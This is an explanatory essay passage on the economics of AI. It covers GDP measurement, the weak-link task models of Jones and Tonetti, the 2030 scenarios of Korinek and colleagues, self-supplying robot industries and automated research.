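The order raises GDP five times as much, but only because more people and machines are working. The increases in labour and capital, weighted by their income shares of 64% and 36%, account for the full 4%, so there is no productivity gain.

Official figures could easily suggest that firms have found better ways of making things, even though none has. Output per hour rises by about 0.4%, because manufacturing uses more capital per worker than the rest of the economy. If statisticians count idle machines as already in use, they see no increase in capital when the machines start up again, and would record a 1.7% gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

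For this reason, some economists adjust TFP for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. Horwich reports that one such measure, from the San Francisco Fed, has trended down since 2024. That makes it harder to argue that AI has already produced a productivity boom, although the adjustment is an estimate.

The national accounts record a new data centre as investment while companies are building it, and the GDP from its construction remains in the figures for those years even if the centre later stands empty. A household's subscription to an AI service counts as consumption. A business subscription is an intermediate purchase, so it adds to the AI company's value added and reduces the customer's by the same amount. Any further gain has to appear in what the customer produces.

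Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI, needs $3 million less staff time and lowers its fees by $2 million for the same work. If its former staff find equally productive jobs elsewhere, real GDP rises by $2 million. But Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If they mistake the lower fees for less legal work, they will miss the entire gain.

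The evidence from users is still mixed. By Soto and colleagues' measure, labour productivity grew 1.3 points faster in the most exposed industries than in the least exposed in early 2026, but the gap was 1.8 points in early 2019, well before ChatGPT. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives and found that many firms use AI, but not very intensively. The executives believe AI has raised productivity by more than their firms' figures show. They attribute the gains mainly to innovation and higher demand, rather than to the lower costs that most production-network estimates measure.

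The data centres may still prove worthwhile even though productivity gains are weak now, because past technologies took years to raise productivity after companies invested in them. But strong GDP growth during construction isn't evidence that they will. In the three-industry economy, an order for 10 billion dollars of servers raises GDP by the same amount whether their owner later uses them to design medicines or never uses them.

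## Jones and Tonetti's simulations: advanced AI when some tasks hold out

If AI eventually did some kinds of work in unlimited amounts at no cost, Hulten's theorem couldn't estimate the effect on GDP. It multiplies the productivity gain by a Domar weight, and an unlimited gain times any weight is unlimited. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, built a model for such cases and found that GDP could rise surprisingly little, because the tasks people still do would be weak links that hold back everything else.

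### Unlimited work in part of the economy

Divide all the work in the economy into two groups of tasks. AI makes the output of one group, X, unlimited and leaves the output of the rest, R, unchanged. If the elasticity of substitution between them is σ, total output Y follows

Y^(−k) = aX^(−k) + bR^(−k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ,

and a and b are constants. When tasks are complements, σ is below 1 and k is positive. In competitive markets, each term on the right, divided by the total, equals that group's share of costs. So if X has a cost share of s, the term for R starts out as (1 − s) times the total. As X grows without limit, its own term shrinks to zero and only the term for R remains. Therefore

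new Y^(−k) = (1 − s) × old Y^(−k),

new Y ÷ old Y = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

At σ = ½ the factor is 1/(1 − s), a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. By the same rule, if your commute is 30 minutes on a train and 70 minutes of walking, an instant train would cut the journey from 100 minutes to 70, so you could make 43% more trips in the same time.

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so with σ = ½, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2%. Unlimited output of work that makes up 30% of GDP would raise it by 43%.

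These figures assume that everyone else carries on as before and that the programmers do nothing useful with their free time. If the people and equipment that AI replaces are as productive elsewhere as those already there, R also rises, by a factor of 1/(1 − s), and the exponent becomes 1/(σ − 1). The table shows the rise in output, in per cent, under both assumptions:

| σ | 2% share, people stay idle | 2% share, people move | 30% share, people stay idle | 30% share, people move |
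|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 9 | 56 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 43 | 104 |
| 0.8 | 8.4 | 10.6 | 316 | 495 |

If the automated tasks have a 30% share and no workers move between tasks, output rises 43% when σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, and fourfold when σ is 0.8. At σ = 1 no task limits output, so even making software alone free would make output unlimited.

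What displaced people do next matters more when σ is low. At σ = 0.3, the gain from the 30% share is 17% if they stay idle and 66% if they all find equally productive work. The actual gain is probably between the two, since a lawyer can retrain as an electrician, but it takes time.

Jones and Tonetti have lowered their value for σ. In slides from January 2026, they used 0.5, put cognitive work at a third of GDP, and found that an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by 50%. In the March version of the paper they used 0.3, which lowers the gain to about 19%. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by Jones in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by only 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2.

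Weak links also affect how fast AI could do harm. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the benefits come only once machines can do nearly every task, while an attacker needs to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system. The oil and gas shocks had the same asymmetry.

### What computers earn

A computer chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in American private business rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. Jones and Tonetti see this as a sign that σ is below 1, because as computing became much cheaper, businesses bought far more of it but spent a smaller share of their money on it.

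But the share fell too little to show that σ is as low as 0.3. If computing had become 100 times cheaper since 2000 relative to everything else, and computers still did only the tasks they did then, their share would have dropped from 4.3% to under 0.2% with σ = 0.3. With σ = 0.9, it would have dropped to 2.8%, close to the actual figure. Jones and Tonetti can still defend the lower value, because computers also took over new tasks, which pushed their share back up. But we can't tell from the share alone whether the elasticity is low and there was a lot of automation, or the elasticity is higher and there was little.

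Jones and Tonetti base their choice of σ = 0.3 mainly on studies of how easily firms replace workers with capital. Those studies find elasticities of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which Jones and Tonetti treat as upper limits because firms in the data can also respond to expensive labour by automating more tasks. The parameter σ measures only substitution between tasks, with the division of work between people and machines held fixed.

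### Automation since 1950

In the model, either a worker or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm switches to the machine at the moment when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. This gives

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people),

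where the baseline includes people's own improvement at their tasks and everything unrelated to automation. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are

1.2% a year ≈ −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%.

Nearly all of the growth therefore comes from machines improving faster than people. (The baseline excludes gains from better education, which the official statistics count separately.)

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but firms had kept the 1950 division of tasks between workers and machines. By their estimate, at least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Machines would have become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, making those tasks so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero; it was actually 42% in 2023. When they freeze automation in 1987 instead,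 the software and retail industries each lose about half of their later TFP growth.

An AI model that keeps getting better at programming will therefore soon add little to growth. Growth continues only if AI also takes over tasks it couldn't do before.

The historical result depends on a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector and judge how far firms had automated each one at various dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of private business tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate was half as high, the gap between machines and people could be as small as 0.1 points a year instead of at least 3.6, and automation might explain very little. The result also depends on the elasticity, since the lost growth falls from 87% to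 57% at σ = 0.1 and rises to 134% at σ = 0.5, which means TFP would have declined.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation, a safer figure to remember than 87%.

### Two simulated futures

To simulate the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises. Part of the extra output goes to research, which machines also increasingly do, and the research produces more ideas.

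One simulation continues the pattern of private business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than under steady growth.

The other simulation treats the whole economy like the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite by about 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so the date is best read as the point where the model stops being usable.

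Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three assumptions about the last tasks: machines eventually do everything, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3%, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve. But in the simulation where historical trends continue, the three paths look almost identical for the next 75 years. We may therefore be unable to tell from the next few decades of data which path the economy is on.

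The model's long-run growth rate is very sensitive to the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In the case where the human share shrinks towards zero,

Φ ≈ (improvement of people + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ GDP growth.

If history continues, this is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or about 1. The computer calibration gives about 2. When Φ is below 1, growth settles at

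long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ).

Jones and Tonetti's exact value of Φ for the history calibration is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year. If Φ were 0.90, it would grow by 9% a year, and if Φ were 1 or more, growth would have no limit. In the January slides, with σ = 0.5, Φ was 1.4 and income became infinite after about 178 years.

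The forecasts for this century changed much less between versions than the long-run ones did. In January, Jones and Tonetti put output in 2060 at 19% above trend, and in the March version they put it at 13%. Both times they assumed that automation continues at its historical pace, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

### Three scenarios to 2030

Jones is also a co-author of a model that leaves the pace of automation open. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, let the user choose how much work AI can do by 2030, how widely firms use it and how much it helps. They attach no probabilities to their three scenarios:

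| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
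| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Jones and Tonetti estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that firms used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The extreme scenario requires that share of all work to reach 30% in three and a half years.

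The TFP gain comes from nearly the same multiplication as in Acemoglu's estimate. In the extreme scenario, labour's 60% share of income × 50% × 60% × 0.8 (the logarithm of the productivity gain) is about 14%. The full model, with σ = 0.5, gives 13.4%. GDP rises much more than TFP because the capital stock grows by 56%, more than offsetting the higher unemployment.

The extra capital is also an assumption. If investors respond only weakly to higher returns, GDP rises by 21% instead of 32%, and the average wage ends up 9% lower than without AI. If they supply any amount of capital at the old rate of return, GDP rises by 43% and the average wage by 30%.

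In the main version of the extreme scenario, the average wage rises by 9.7%, but office and professional workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and 17.9% of them are unemployed. Everyone else earns 33.6% more. Electricians and care workers, for example, do tasks that now limit output, so their work becomes more valuable even though AI doesn't make them better at it.

Korinek and colleagues' growth rate of 15.4% in 2030 is more than twice what Jones and Tonetti get for that year when every industry behaves like computers. The two results are compatible because Korinek and colleagues assume a pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti try to derive from history. Such growth couldn't last if AI did only cognitive work, which earns about 37% of GDP in their model. At σ = ½, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by 60% if the displaced workers did nothing, and by about 155%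 if they were all equally productive elsewhere. Growth of 15% a year would use up those gains in roughly four to seven years, though extra capital would stretch the period. Further growth would need machines that can do physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out robots, which is the main reason they stop at 2030.

They also surveyed 10,980 American adults about the model's inputs and ran the model on the answers of those who replied to every question. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario. This helps show what people expect, but it is little evidence of what AI will do.

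### Can automation speed up?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) argues that the weak-link model contains little that is specific to AI. In the model, a new idea improves machines by the same proportion on every task, but real firms would aim their research at whatever holds them back, where a breakthrough is worth most.

This is a good objection, but firms had the same incentive in the past, and private businesses still automated only about 2% of their remaining tasks a year. Research will break this pattern only if AI makes it easier to solve problems on which money and effort have had little effect. Coey suspects that it will, because AI helps scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. If so, parameters estimated from the past 40 years would be out of date.

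Coey also suggests treating AI agents as digital workers, separate from people and ordinary machines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, an agent already counts as capital that can fully replace a worker on the tasks it can do, so a separate category would change the forecast only if firms can multiply or improve agents faster than other machines. That seems likely because copying software costs almost nothing, although every copy needs chips and electricity to run.

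AI may also help people with the tasks they keep. A nurse who gets better advice on doses can look after more patients, but in the model either a person or a machine does each task alone. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, a figure they chose partly by introspection. If AI raised that to 2%, growth would eventually settle at 2% a year instead of 0.5%, even if people kept some tasks forever.

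In the fastest scenario in a later version of the Jones and Tonetti paper, growth reaches 13% in 2040. The investor Peter McCluskey, writing on the blog Bayesian Investor, expects at least 30% by then because he thinks general-purpose robots should match a typical human worker around 2030. Once machines can do every task that growth requires, people are no longer the weak link, so the value of σ hardly matters.

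Jones and Tonetti's own model supports this last step, because growth in it explodes when machines do every task. They disagree with McCluskey about when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti expect people to be needed for several more decades to help a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewire a renovated building or run a kindergarten class. McCluskey thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth depends on.

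This would be a sharp break from the past. By the ChatGPT measure, people still did 19% of private business tasks in 2023. By a rough calculation, firms would have to automate about 17% of the remaining tasks every year to reduce that to 1% by 2040. That is ten times the historical rate and four times the rate in the computer industry. McCluskey correctly objects that the historical data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what general-purpose AI can do. But McCluskey's evidence for a break is METR's data on task length, which come mostly from software work. We don't yet know whether robots will improve as quickly.

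Economists seem to disagree less about timing than McCluskey and Jones do. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) find that experts' forecasts differ mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. If so, better forecasts of AI capabilities would not bring their growth forecasts much closer together.

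### Industries that supply one another

*The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, an essay by a manufacturing engineer on the forum LessWrong, rejects using the weak-link formula for large changes. When factories grew during the industrial revolution, farms didn't have to grow in proportion. The essay describes a hypothetical group of automated mines, metalworks, machine-tool makers and robot factories that supply one another. This group could keep expanding even if AI never replaced a doctor and no city ever built more housing.

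The Leontief framework shows what the group would need. Let A now contain only the purchases that the group's industries make from one another, and let m list what each of them needs from outside per unit of output, including labour. The outside inputs per unit of the group's final output are then

m(I − A)⁻¹.

In the three-industry economy, business services and manufacturing form a group of this kind. They buy from each other and from themselves but never from care, so labour is their only outside input. A dollar of manufactured goods takes 33 cents of output from business services and $1.48 from manufacturing. At 60 and 25 cents of wages per dollar of sales, that comes to

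0.60 × 0.328 + 0.25 × 1.475 = 0.57,

or 57 cents of wages for each dollar of goods.

Suppose AI and robots do 95% of this work. A dollar of goods then needs less than 3 cents of human labour, and the two industries can grow 20-fold with their original staff. If every care worker joined them, they could grow about 29-fold. After that they would run out of people, however good their machines were. The 20-fold figure is the weak-link limit again, 1/(1 − 0.95), now applied within the group. This limit rises quickly as more of the work is automated. At 99%, the original staff would be enough for 100-fold growth.

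While labour isn't scarce, the speed of growth depends on how long the group takes to build copies of itself. If each dollar of annual net output requires $3 of robots, machines and buildings, and a tenth of these wear out every year, a group that reinvests everything grows by

1/3 − 1/10 = 23% a year.

Much faster growth would require cheaper equipment. The essay describes this as realistic, based on firsthand observation of factories that built machines in-house for a small fraction of what suppliers charged.

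Besides labour, a real group would need ore, energy, land and permits from outside, along with products it can't yet make. The author compares purchases such as semiconductors and rare earths to vitamins, which a body needs only in small amounts. But if the group grows tenfold, it needs ten times as many chips, unless it learns to use fewer. If chipmakers can only double their output, chips become the weak link, and their price rises until the group's growth slows. The group also has to pay for its chips with its own goods, which lose value as they become more plentiful.

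One commenter on the essay objects that almost every product depends on steel, concrete and copper wire within about three steps of the supply chain. On this view, a self-supplying group would have to include most of a large country's industries, and the weak-link formula would apply to it much as it does to the whole economy. The author replies that the group could be far smaller than today's manufacturing sector, because most factories make consumer goods, but concedes that the formula's limit will hold until AI has closed enough of the gaps in the supply chain.

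An input-output table could help determine how large the group must be, since its Leontief inverse shows every industry that robot-making relies on. It doesn't show which of those industries AI could run without people. Hub suppliers such as electricity and wholesale trade would almost certainly have to be in the group or sell to it.

Much of this argument is about which work is essential. The economist Pascual Restrepo, in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and supplementary if it can. Making chips is a bottleneck for the robot factories, but running a kindergarten is supplementary, because the factories can expand without more teachers. Restrepo expects the economy to automate all bottleneck work as computing power grows, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Jones and Tonetti instead treat every task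 as essential, so in their model a shortage of teachers eventually limits output, just as a shortage of chips does.

The better view depends partly on whether we want to predict GDP or how well people live. GDP counts the robots that a robot factory builds for its own expansion, so GDP could grow very fast while the supply of childcare barely changed. In a presentation for the Bank of England, Korinek describes a similar split between a fast-growing machine economy and a human economy, where work that needs a "human touch" is the bottleneck. Goods from the machine economy keep getting cheaper, and if things go well, people become much richer. But they would still find it hard to get more of what only other people can provide.

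### Automated research

AI could also weaken these limits by helping researchers find ways to automate the tasks it can't yet do. But research also has weak links. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

If AI could do unlimited amounts of the work that makes up half of research costs, the same people and laboratories would produce twice as much research at σ = ½. Korinek and colleagues use an estimate that each 1% of extra research eventually adds about 0.35% to the stock of useful ideas, because new ideas become harder to find. Doubling research would therefore raise that stock by about 27%, but only over decades.

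In Korinek and colleagues' own scenarios, AI's effect through research is tiny. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030. They assume that research spending stays the same share of GDP as it would have been without AI, and that new ideas don't make AI better. The user of their model sets AI's improvement directly, so that setting has to include any help AI gives its own developers. Korinek and colleagues say that their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound, and that it shouldn't reassure anyone who worries about AI speeding up its own development.

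The best current evidence comes from software and AI research, where METR's tests show AI completing far longer tasks than it could in early 2025. It would be strange if machines were taking over this work at only 2% a year, or even at the 4% that Jones and Tonetti measured for the computer industry. Coey's doubts about relying on history therefore look justified for AI research.

METR's results don't show the share of research costs that AI still can't reduce. A laboratory that designs ten times as many experiments also needs the chips, materials and time to run them. If these inputs are weak links, laboratories that use AI heavily should spend a growing share of their budgets on them, just as spending on oil rose when oil ran short. That share could stop growing if AI made experiments cheaper or reduced the number needed.
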